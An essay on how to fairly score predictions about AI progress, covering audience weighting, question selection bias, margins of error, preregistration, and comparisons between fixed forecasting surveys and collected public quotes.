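The 23% is the share of predictions that failed. To estimate how often the public hears a wrong prediction, a scorer should weight each prediction by its audience. Suppose each prediction by a famous person reached 36,000 people and each of the others reached 1,000. The famous people's predictions then reached 3.6 million readers in total and the others 900,000, which gives famous people 80% of the audience. The audience-weighted failure rate is 80% of 50% plus 20% of 20%, or 44%.

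Both figures come from the same 100 predictions. The 44% is right for a newspaper reader deciding how much to trust the next confident denial in the news. For judging whether people who doubted AI agents were generally mistaken, the right figure is 23%, because a larger audience doesn't give a person's judgement more weight.

Researchers should measure each prediction's audience soon after publication. If people later share the famous failed predictions to mock them, and this doubles their readership, the weighted failure rate rises from 44% to 60% even though no more predictions have failed.

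Audience weights can also make a scorecard depend on very few predictions. Statisticians estimate how many equally weighted predictions a sample is equivalent to by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of their squares. If one prediction in a sample of 100 has half the audience and the other 99 share the rest equally, the sample is equivalent to about four equally weighted predictions.

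### Choosing predictions by their probability

A compiler may also want to balance easy and hard predictions, so that easy ones don't dominate the list. An appendix to *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) explains why doing so can make good forecasters look bad.

Lee and colleagues asked language models to predict events in simulated worlds, including the strategy game FreeCiv. They could pause a game and replay the rest 1,000 times, so they had a good estimate of each event's true probability. For one set of 750 questions, they drew equally from five probability bands between 5% and 95%, although most of the possible questions were near the ends of that range.

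They illustrate the danger with a simplified case. Suppose events have an average probability of 20%, and a forecaster knows this but can't tell which events are more likely. The best forecast is then 20% every time. The penalty for each forecast is the squared difference between it and the event's true probability. This forecaster's average penalty is lower than that of someone who always says 50%, by (0.5 − 0.2)², or 0.09.

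Now suppose that a compiler picks events so that their probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The average penalty for always saying 50% is 1/12, or about 0.083. For the informed forecaster it is

**1/12 + (0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.173**

The informed forecaster now does worse by 0.09, although neither forecaster has changed any forecasts. The compiler used the probabilities to choose the questions, and the forecasters could not have known this.

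The effect was small in the FreeCiv results. When Lee and colleagues weighted the questions to undo the even spread within the set, the models' average penalty rose only from 0.141 to 0.143, and their ranking barely changed. The penalty for always saying 50% rose from 0.075 to 0.096, which was still lower than any model's. The choice of questions had made the constant forecast look better, but it didn't explain why the models did worse than that forecast.

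The same thing can happen to a sceptic. Suppose a sceptic makes 900 predictions that each have a 10% chance of failing and 100 that each have a 50% chance. About 14% of all the predictions will fail, but if the compiler draws 50 from each group for balance, about 30% of the sample will fail. Weights could correct this only if the compiler knew which predictions belonged in which group, and nobody can replay the real world 1,000 times to find out.

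Choosing questions by features the forecaster could see, such as topic or deadline, doesn't have this effect. The compiler can therefore safely divide the list by task or deadline, but not by how likely each failure looks in hindsight.

Selecting predictions by starting from outcomes is even worse. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work showing that scoring only the cases where an extreme event happened rewards forecasters who exaggerate its probability. If you listed surprising advances in AI and gave credit to anyone who predicted them, people who predict a breakthrough every month would score highest.

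### How precise is the result?

If 30 out of 100 randomly drawn predictions failed, and the predictions are independent, the 95% range for the true failure rate is about 21% to 39%. The usual formula for the margin of error is

**1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/100) = 9 percentage points**

The margin of error is largest when half the predictions fail, and even then it is just under 10 percentage points for a sample of 100. *The use of 'PICO for synthesis' and methods for synthesis without meta-analysis* planned a sample of 100 reviews partly for this reason. Halving the margin takes four times as many predictions.

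Predictions by the same person are not independent, though. Someone who underestimates agents will tend to be wrong about several tasks at once, so the tenth prediction by one person adds less information than the first prediction by somebody new. If each speaker contributes k predictions and the correlation between the outcomes of any two by the same speaker is c, the number of independent predictions that the sample is worth is

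**n / (1 + (k − 1) × c)**

With 100 predictions, ten per speaker, and a correlation of 0.2 between predictions by the same speaker, the sample is as precise as about 36 independent predictions (100/2.8). The 95% range widens to about 15% to 45%.

Collecting more predictions from the same people adds little information. If the ten speakers contributed 100 predictions each, the sample of 1,000 would be equivalent to only 48 independent predictions, and no number of predictions from those ten could raise that above 50. A sample of 100 predictions from 50 speakers, two from each, would be equivalent to about 83. The compiler can get a similar benefit by drawing speakers first and then one or two predictions from each, with weights if some speakers made many more predictions than others.

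Predictions by different people can be linked as well. If 30 people in the sample predicted that agents would be unable to do a particular task, one new model could prove them all wrong. The compiler should treat those 30 predictions as a group when calculating the margin of error, or the result will look more certain than it is.

The margin shrinks if the sample includes most of the frame. If the frame held only 120 predictions and the compiler scored 100 of them, the margin would be under 4 points instead of 9, because only 20 outcomes would be unknown. But Doerfler and colleagues point out that the smaller margin applies only if the question is about the particular cases in the frame. If the compiler wants to know how reliable sceptics are in general, the 120 predictions are themselves a sample of what sceptics might have said, and the margin is still 9 points.

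### Publishing every exclusion

Page and colleagues ask reviewers to show how many records they had at each stage, ideally in a diagram. The compiler's version might look like this.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Search results | 6,000 |
| Different articles and transcripts | 5,200 |
| Possible predictions found in them | 3,000 |
| Statements that met the rules | 1,400 |
| Distinct predictions after merging repeats | 1,000 |
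| Predictions drawn and scored | 100 |

The compiler should also give reasons for rejecting the 1,600 statements that didn't meet the rules. For example, 700 may have been about the present, 500 may have had no suitable deadline, 300 may not have been about agents and 100 may have reported someone else's opinion.

Borderline cases should be reported individually as well as in the totals. Page and colleagues ask reviewers to name studies that seem to qualify but were left out, and to explain why. For a scorecard, it takes little extra work to go further and publish a spreadsheet of all 3,000 statements, with a link to each one, each screener's decision and the rule behind it. Readers who disagree with an exclusion can then reverse it and redraw the sample with the same seed.

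## What changes when the list is fixed before outcomes are known?

A compiler can publish the list of predictions and the rules for judging them before anyone knows the outcomes, so that the outcomes can't influence which predictions are chosen. This practice, called registration, comes from clinical trials, where a researcher who decides what to report after seeing the results can make a useless treatment look good.

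### Heart trials and psychology

A trial of a heart drug may measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and other outcomes. Researchers who wait until the end to choose the main outcome can pick one that happened to improve. The US register ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, requires them to name the main outcome in advance.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered in advance, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later trials were registered before publication, and only two (8%) did.

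Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant improvement in some other measure of heart health. Without registration, researchers might have presented that measure as the main outcome, and about half would have looked successful, close to the earlier 57%. Kaplan and Irvin warn that these results don't prove registration caused the drop. Routine care was also improving, for example, which left new treatments less room to help.

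Psychologists took up registration about a decade later, with mixed results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of Registered Reports, where a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before the researchers collect any data. But *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones and did not find fewer positive results among the preregistered ones. This comparison excluded Registered Reports, so no journal had reviewed the plans in advance.

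Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, suggest that registration works only when somebody scrutinises the plans and researchers can't hide them. They studied a register of parapsychology experiments at the University of Edinburgh. Its administrators ask for revisions to almost every plan and don't let researchers change or withdraw a plan after testing begins. The registered experiments supported 16% of their hypotheses, compared with 46.6% for unregistered experiments in the same journals. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the result gives reason to doubt that posting a list on a blog is enough.

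### Predictions, rules and searches

A compiler with hundreds of predictions to choose from has the same kind of freedom as a researcher with a dozen outcomes. There are three things the compiler can register to limit it:

- the predictions themselves, so that nobody can drop or add one later
- the rules for judging them, so that nobody can pick a convenient reading later
- the protocol for a search of past statements, including the sources, search terms, eligibility rules and method of sampling.

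If the predictions are fixed in advance but the scoring rules are not, people can still dispute the scores. In 2025 the State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American ones on "a major leaderboard", and gave two examples. It later counted the prediction as correct because the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked first on one web development leaderboard, while noting that Kimi K3 did not lead overall. Naming the exact leaderboards in advance would have settled whether this result counted.

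Once the outcomes are known, a compiler can register only the search protocol, which gives weaker protection. Someone who remembers that sceptics did badly in 2023 can start the search in that year, perhaps without noticing that the memory influenced the choice. *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* (Baldwin, Pingault and colleagues, 2022) describes a worse case, in which researchers try several analyses of existing data and then register the one that gave a notable result. For a scorecard, three possible start dates, two sets of sources and two rules for borderline statements give 12 possible searches. If their failure rates range from 25% to 55%, a compiler who tries all 12 can publish either figure as the result of a registered search.

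Baldwin and colleagues recommend that researchers declare what they already know about the data. They also suggest running every defensible version of the analysis and reporting all the results, which here would mean publishing all 12 failure rates. Another suggestion is to explore a random part of the data and test the conclusions on the rest. A compiler could use a random third of the statements to work out the eligibility rules, register them, and score only the other two thirds. The compiler would still know how AI had progressed, but could no longer adjust the rules to improve the final result.

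Armstrong advised readers of the MIRI dataset to choose their criteria before dating the predictions, and asked them to report their results whether or not those results agreed with his. If only people with surprising results publish, the published reanalyses will also be a biased sample.

The protocol should be public before screening starts. *The nuts and bolts of PROSPERO*, which describes an international register of medical reviews, calls this ideal, but the register accepts reviews until researchers have finished extracting their data. A compiler of predictions who registered that late would have read every statement and could probably guess the failure rate.

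Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) registered the inclusion rules for *Frontier Lag*, a study of how often academic papers draw conclusions about "AI" in general after testing particular, often outdated, models. They collected 112,303 records and used a language model to pick out 18,574 that qualified.

Even with a registered plan, their search missed many qualifying papers. They checked a random sample of 9,379 other records on related topics, and 336 of these qualified. From this they estimated that the search had found only about 60% of the qualifying papers on those topics since 2023. They also departed from the plan by using a cheaper language model than the one they had registered. But they disclosed the change, and because the original plan is public, readers can see what they altered.

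*Establishing a Minimum Dataset for Prospective Registration of Systematic Reviews* cites a check that found a major change between the protocol and the published version in 43 of 47 medical reviews. Nobody could tell how many of the changes were biased and how many were sensible responses to what the reviewers had found.

### Registering other people's predictions

Most people who predict what AI will do never register their predictions, but someone else can do it for them. jessicata does this on LessWrong, judging older predictions and recording new ones in a yearly post. In the post for 2025, jessicata judged 12 predictions about that year. One was correct, one was partly correct, and ten were false, mostly false or probably false. The post also records 73 predictions made in 2025 about dates from 2026 to 2050.

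Only six of the 12 predictions had been on a list before their outcomes were known. One of these was jessicata's guess, recorded in *2023 in AI predictions*, that language models would still fail some simple word puzzles. The other six were made in 2025 about 2025, and the post collected and judged them at the same time. Five predictions in each group were false. The remaining one was partly correct in the first group and correct in the second. This similarity is reassuring, but with only six predictions in each group, even a strong tendency to pick failed predictions for the second group could go unnoticed.

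jessicata calls the list a convenience sample and prefers specific predictions about the near future, because they can be judged sooner. The post also admits a selection effect: people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI soon. Only about a dozen of the 73 stored predictions deny that AI will do or change something by a certain time. The list will therefore show more about enthusiasts than about sceptics, and it has no defined sampling frame that would let anyone work out what is missing. One reader suggested a script to collect every empirical prediction by about 100 AI influencers. That would provide a frame, though one made up entirely of people with large audiences.

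Storing a prediction under a year partly determines how it will be read. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever said it would take "five to twenty" years for AI to learn as well as a person, and his prediction is stored under 2045, the end of that range. Another researcher, Andrew Ng, said AI able to do any intellectual task is decades away or longer, and his prediction is also stored under 2045. Sutskever's prediction fails if it hasn't come true by the end of that year, while Ng's fails if such AI arrives earlier, and 2045 is roughly when someone could first call it right.

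The rules for judging were not fixed in advance. Dario Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The prediction was judged "False in the relevant sense", with a note that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. That may be the best reading, but someone chose it after the deadline. A definition registered beforehand, such as the share of new code at five named companies, would have left less room for dispute.

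### Cotra's ten tasks

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, published predictions in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She named five tasks that she thought AI would probably be able to do by 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on 31 December 2026, and five that it probably would not. She was about 80% confident in each prediction, so she expected to get about four out of five right in each group.

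She scored all ten in Planned Obsolescence as of 13 August, nearly five months early.

| Area | Expected in 2026 | Status in August | Not expected in 2026 | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not yet |
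| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Not yet | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not yet |
| Making games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent game, such as a ten-hour text adventure | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

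The mathematics paper prompted the review. AI had settled more than a dozen open questions by then, and Cotra decided her prediction had clearly failed. When she posted about it, several people objected that AI agents still couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. She concluded that AI had beaten the prediction "in spirit", because she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics.

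Her August score depends on how "not yet" is counted. The table below leaves out the birthday party, lists the visual novel as done and uses her verdict on the mathematics paper.

| Counting rule | Right among tasks she expected | Right among tasks she did not expect |
|---|---|---|
| Count only tasks AI has done | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Count "not yet" as "no" | 3 of 4 | 4 of 5 |

Counting only finished tasks makes all of Cotra's optimistic predictions look right and all her sceptical ones look wrong. Treating "not yet" as "no" creates the opposite bias, because AI could still do more of the tasks by December. If AI also made both videos, which Cotra would not have found very surprising, the second row would become 4 of 4 and 3 of 5. As with other early surprises, a compiler should therefore report only the status of each task until the deadline, and then calculate a success rate.

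### When a failure prompts the scoring

Cotra had already revisited one of her January forecasts. She had predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed about half the time at 24-hour software tasks, which by METR's measure are tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. A model released in February was estimated to manage 12-hour tasks. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence, ten months before the deadline, that her forecast was much too conservative, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours.

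Both times, she looked again because AI had progressed faster than she expected. Slow progress rarely prompts a review in the same way, because people seldom report what AI has not done. When she scored her 2025 forecasts after the year had ended, she found that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark but greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

Scoring predictions when they attract attention can bias the results even if the list was chosen perfectly. Suppose a compiler registers 50 sceptical predictions and 10 of them fail, a failure rate of 20%. Failures make news, so the compiler scores eight of the 10. The 40 successes attract little notice, and the compiler scores only eight of them. The published failure rate is therefore 50%. In the selection formula, r is 4, although the compiler registered every prediction before its outcome was known.

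Scoring the whole list whenever one item attracts attention, as Cotra did in August, removes most of this bias. A little remains because a failure still determines the review date. If the first failure on a list of ten happens in August, a review just before it would show no failures and one just after it would show one failure. Fixing the review dates in advance removes the remaining bias.

### What to register

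Each prediction needs its own entry. As an example, the LessWrong list stores under 2026 a prediction by Gary Marcus that humanoid robots for the home would be "all demo and very little product". A compiler registering it at the start of 2026 might have written this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source text | The full sentence, with a link and a saved copy of the page |
| Date of statement | The day Marcus published it |
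| Agreed reading | Wrong if companies deliver more than 10,000 humanoid robots to paying households worldwide, otherwise right |
| Deadline | 31 December 2026 |
| Judge | Two named people, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Review dates | 30 June 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| If nobody can judge it | Report it as unjudged and keep it in the total |

The threshold of 10,000 is arbitrary, but it's better to argue about it in January than after the sales figures come out. The compiler should ask Marcus whether he accepts the reading, and if he doesn't answer, the entry should say the reading is the compiler's. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities, similarly requires developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also report whether they registered this publicly or with a credible third party.

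Naming the judge matters most when a task is hard to test. Cotra wrote in January that for such tasks she would rely on friends who understood AI well. In August she got much of her help from two AI models, Fable and Sol. Fable's answer was that AI had probably organised a birthday party without anybody documenting it, and Sol's was that it probably hadn't. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer but settled on "unclear". A registration could have stated in advance whether an undocumented success counts.

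The wording of each prediction also has to stay fixed. In the copy of Cotra's January list on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI had to match "a top player" at *Slay the Spire 2*. The August post compares AI with a top player who has had 50 hours of practice, which is an easier standard. The change didn't affect the verdict because AI was well short of both standards, but it could have in a closer case.

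Readers should also be able to see which predictions a compiler has dropped. Baldwin and colleagues cite a check of 67 clinical trials in leading medical journals. On average, the trial reports included only 58% of the outcomes specified and added about five new ones without disclosing the change. A compiler could likewise drop and add predictions, or register five lists and publish only the most striking one. A public register that keeps abandoned lists visible makes such selection easier to notice.

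### Objections to registration

Compilers still choose what to list, and one who forecasts well can bias the list without knowing any outcomes. Suppose 30 of 100 open predictions will fail, and a compiler who dislikes the people who made them registers the 40 that look weakest. If 18 of those fail, the listed failure rate is 45% instead of 30%. With hindsight, the same compiler could have listed only the 30 failures. Registration therefore limits the bias but doesn't prevent it, whereas drawing the 40 at random from a defined sampling frame would prevent it.

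Including only predictions that are easy to judge can also skew a list. Cotra notes that she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Sceptics often doubt that AI can handle work that is hard to specify, such as exercising judgement over a long project. A list that excludes those doubts but keeps doubts about well-defined tasks will probably make sceptics look less accurate than they are.

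Speakers may also become vaguer once they know their predictions are being scored. If a commentator used to make 20 clear predictions a year and now makes eight, dropping the riskiest ones, the failure rate may fall even if the commentator's foresight has not improved. To detect this, the compiler can report what share of each year's statements were too vague to register. Registering statements without telling the speakers would avoid the problem, but then the speakers could not agree to how the compiler interprets them. One compromise is to contact a random half of the speakers and see whether they become vaguer than the rest.

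The most practical objection is that results take years. Of the 73 predictions stored on LessWrong, 16 are listed under 2026, 21 under 2027 to 2029, and 36 under 2030 or later. By then, many of the arguments those 36 were meant to settle may no longer interest anyone. Registering only predictions about the next year or two would give results sooner, but only for short-term predictions.

A compiler who needs a result now will have to search past statements under a registered protocol, even though this gives weaker protection. The compiler will also find unresolved predictions during that search, and can register all of them, or a random sample, with almost no extra work.

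## Do fixed question lists give a different verdict from collected quotes?

Another way to avoid choosing among people's statements is to ask everyone the same list of questions. This prevents anyone from judging a forecaster by their best or worst remark, and it includes people who would never publish a prediction.

Several organisations have asked forecasters fixed lists of questions about AI, and those forecasters mostly expected too little progress. AI Forecast Ledger, which collects prominent public predictions, mostly shows people expecting too much. But the people and topics also differ, so how the predictions were chosen may explain only part of the contrast.

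### A survey about 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest recruited 421 people, mainly through X and its own newsletter, to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Seven of the 11 questions had numerical answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, reviewed the results.

| Question | Level at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
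| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

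The median forecast was too low on five of the seven questions, though only slightly on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. The Cybench result was 20 percentage points above the median, and revenue was nearly twice the median. Forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified and expected much more public concern than there was.

The FrontierMath result was probably partly luck. OpenAI's o3 model raised the record from 2% to about 24% while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30% too low before o3 and about 10% too high afterwards, so the errors partly cancelled out. For OSWorld, Epoch AI first used a result of 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, which raised the median forecast's error from about 6 points to about 13.

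The revenue question made the forecasts worse by giving an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the real figure was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion. The outdated number therefore explains only part of the error.

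The other four questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the danger from its models in four areas. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. It dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework, so nobody could judge that question.

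### Who answered

The participants were typical only of people who follow AI closely. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The median forecast in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, was 2047. Three quarters of the participants gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

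Even people who expected AI to advance unusually fast underestimated revenue, so a more typical group would probably have underestimated it by more. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate, but this doesn't show that people in general predicted the result, since more cautious people would probably have guessed lower.

Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest. They scored slightly worse, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

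The survey also let people give a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. On average across the seven numerical questions, 77% of the ranges contained the answer, close to the 80% expected, but on revenue only 58% did. Only a little over a third of those who answered each question gave a usable range, and they may have been the more careful forecasters.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The exercise involved 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025.

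Four of the resolved questions were about how well AI would do on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
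| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI did better than both groups expected on all four. The same improvements in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so the surprises are closer to one large mistake about the speed of AI progress than to four separate ones. Treating the outcomes as independent would understate the chance of all four happening, putting it at about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'.

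The Olympiad question is also an example of an early surprise. It asked what year AI would win gold, so it would still be open if AI had not won. Without it, the averages rise to 12% and 30%, which are still low.

Earlier contests gave similar results. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes one that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021 with professional forecasters, who greatly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. Forecasters underestimated progress again in his follow-up for 2023. In these contests, AI experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did, the reverse of the tournament result.

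### How Todd chose his forecasts

Todd, who concluded in October 2026 that almost everyone had underestimated AI, combined fixed questions with a personal selection. He started with his own March 2025 article, which argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. He judged about three of its figures for the end of 2026 to be on track and three or four too slow, though he admits that these were not formal forecasts.

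He then scored five formal forecasts he had made for the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which he joined in August 2025. These are his best evidence, because experts, superforecasters and members of the public also answered the same questions.

- On FrontierMath he predicted 32% by the end of 2026, more than most people did. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025.
- On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026. AI reached 53% a year early.
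- Most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour software tasks, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026. It did so in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which was on track.
- Most expected workers to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The figure was 5.7%.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. It was $100 billion by July.

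Only the question about work tasks had reached its deadline when Todd wrote. The other four were early surprises, which can only reveal forecasts that were too pessimistic. Todd's own forecast was that leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026. He thinks this may prove too high, but nobody can count it as a miss until the year is over.

Five questions are a poor basis for a general verdict, because the panel has also answered questions about white-collar jobs in 2030 and other matters that will take years to settle. The forecasts that AI has already exceeded were still too low. Todd notes that he and most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment so far.

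Todd also cites other evidence that he selected himself. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. That is a huge error, but AI progress surprised people most in mathematics, so this question is unlikely to be typical of the survey. Todd also finds that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress.

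### Why the loud predictions look different

AI Forecast Ledger and the fixed lists overlap on one event, the Olympiad gold medal. It accounts for the Ledger's only correct prediction among five settled ones, and it was the outcome that superforecasters in the tournament thought least likely. Both sources record the same result, but they sampled different people. Eliezer Yudkowsky gets credit on the Ledger because he had bet on the gold medal, while most of the tournament's participants had said nothing in public.

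Fixed lists and collected quotes also cover different subjects. Three of the Ledger's four misses are about work: that AI would make radiologists unnecessary, write 90% of code, and join the workforce as agents. The fixed lists are mostly about test scores. AI can beat forecasts on tests while companies take longer than their leaders expected to put it to use. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel making nearly the same argument, but points out that rapid revenue growth counts against it.

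So the contrast doesn't prove that the Ledger picked its quotations unfairly. To measure the effect of selection alone, someone would have to compare people's answers to fixed questions with the remarks that others quote from the same people on the same subjects.

### Lists that forecasters write themselves

The State of AI Report fixes its predictions before the outcomes are known, so its authors can't drop the failures. However, they choose the predictions and grade the results themselves. Full hits make up 48% of the 69 graded predictions, and giving half credit for partial hits raises the score to 57%. For the 2025 predictions (two hits, five partial hits and three misses), half credit raises the score from 20% to 45%.

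The score also depends on the mix of topics. An analysis of the predictions from 2018 to 2024, with half credit for partial hits, gives 75% for the ten about industry and 38% for the four about investment, or 64% overall. If there had been four about industry and ten about investment, with the same score within each topic, the overall score would have been 48%.

The authors defend their score of 57% by pointing out that most of their predictions are about unlikely events, such as a particular company takeover failing. They write that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". This is a fair defence, but to judge how good the score is, readers would need to know how likely other people thought the same predictions were at the time.

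The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own research and becomes superhuman during 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast each quantity moved compared with the scenario, rather than counting correct predictions. It concludes that progress in 2025 was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

That figure comes from averaging over categories of predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. If each prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median is 84%. The project preferred the lower figure because it cares more about what AI can do than how much computing power it uses. That choice is sensible and hard to call self-serving, since it makes the scenario look less accurate. But choosing the weights when the predictions were published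 would have settled which figure to use.

The project also judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on schedule. One passage, about how companies write rules for their models' behaviour, was already true when *AI 2027* came out, and the project admits it was an easy prediction. Another prediction was that companies would update their models "frequently". A reader objected in the comments that the scenario never defined the word, and gave that prediction a B or B minus.

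The AI Futures Project thought the low grade for its prediction about how much AI speeds up AI research was arguably too harsh. It replied that AI had become considerably more helpful between early 2025 and the end of the year, but that its forecast for the end of the year was too high because its estimate for early 2025 had been too high.

The State of AI Report's 57% and the 65% for *AI 2027* don't show which was more accurate, because the first is the share of predictions that came true and the second is the speed of progress relative to the forecast. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that an AI company would reach a value of $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI was worth that much in October. The State of AI Report would probably count that as a miss, while the speed measure would count it as slower progress.

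### What easy questions do to a score

Suppose Ana and Ben both answer 20 hard questions and 80 easy ones.

| | Hard questions | Easy questions | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 of 20 (60%) | 76 of 80 (95%) | 88% |
| Ben | 8 of 20 (40%) | 76 of 80 (95%) | 84% |

The easy questions raise both scores and shrink the gap between them from 20 points to four, but Ana stays ahead. If Ana had answered only the hard questions and Ben had answered all 100, Ben would have beaten her 84% to 60%, even though he was no better than her on either kind. Comparing people on shared questions is safer than comparing hit rates from different lists because nobody can gain an advantage by answering easier questions.

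The same thing happens when people give probabilities. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If an event really has probability p and the forecaster knows this, the expected score is

**p × (1 − p)**

A forecaster who knows an event's true probability has an expected Brier score of 0.25 when that probability is 50%, which is no better than someone who knows nothing and guesses 50%. When the probability is 5%, the expected score is about 0.05.

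Metaculus used this formula to defend its record on AI. A critic had called its forecasts near chance because the community's Brier score was 0.237, but that figure covered only some of the questions. On all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, the score was 0.207. Metaculus calculated that even if the community's probabilities had been exactly right, its score would have been worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Metaculus has an interest in making its record look good, but the formula shows why a Brier score means little without some idea of how hard the questions were.

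### Shared questions can still favour one side

In the tournament, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across the 38 resolved questions. The experts did better on the AI questions, while the superforecasters did better on climate technology. For example, machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million.

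The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both AI and climate technology, which hurt their accuracy on AI and helped it on climate technology. An organiser who asks more questions about AI will therefore make the experts look better, even while treating everyone fairly. A simple rule that predicted no change beat the typical individual forecaster. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. A list full of such questions will make sceptics look better, and a list of rapidly improving benchmarks will do the same for enthusiasts.

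Superforecasters are not always the most cautious group on AI, either. The order of the groups reversed on a question about when AI would beat a 2024 human baseline on a forecasting test. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey in which superforecasters expected this by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2033.

Benchmarks make up much of most AI question lists because they produce a definite number by a definite date. They supplied five of the 11 questions in the survey about 2025. But companies work hard to raise their scores on well-known benchmarks, and the tasks are often tidier than real work. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench's research problems give quick feedback and rarely require doing several things at once, unlike research in a company with millions of lines of code. Someone could therefore be right to doubt that AI will be useful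 in an ordinary office, but few of the questions would test that view.

Even benchmarks, or the way they are tested, can change before a prediction is scored. A major update in July 2025 altered most of OSWorld's tasks. For FrontierMath, the survey's starting figure came from OpenAI's own tests, while the final result came from Epoch AI's, which often give lower scores.

Surveys of volunteers miss some sceptics. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that few people at an AI conference in Berkeley thought AI was practically useless. Such people are probably just as rare among readers of a newsletter that tracks AI progress. Some people who start a survey also don't finish it. The question about RE-Bench was answered by 380 people, but only 317 answered the ones about revenue and public concern. A fair comparison of two forecasters should therefore use only the questions they both answered,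 or adjust for how hard each question was.

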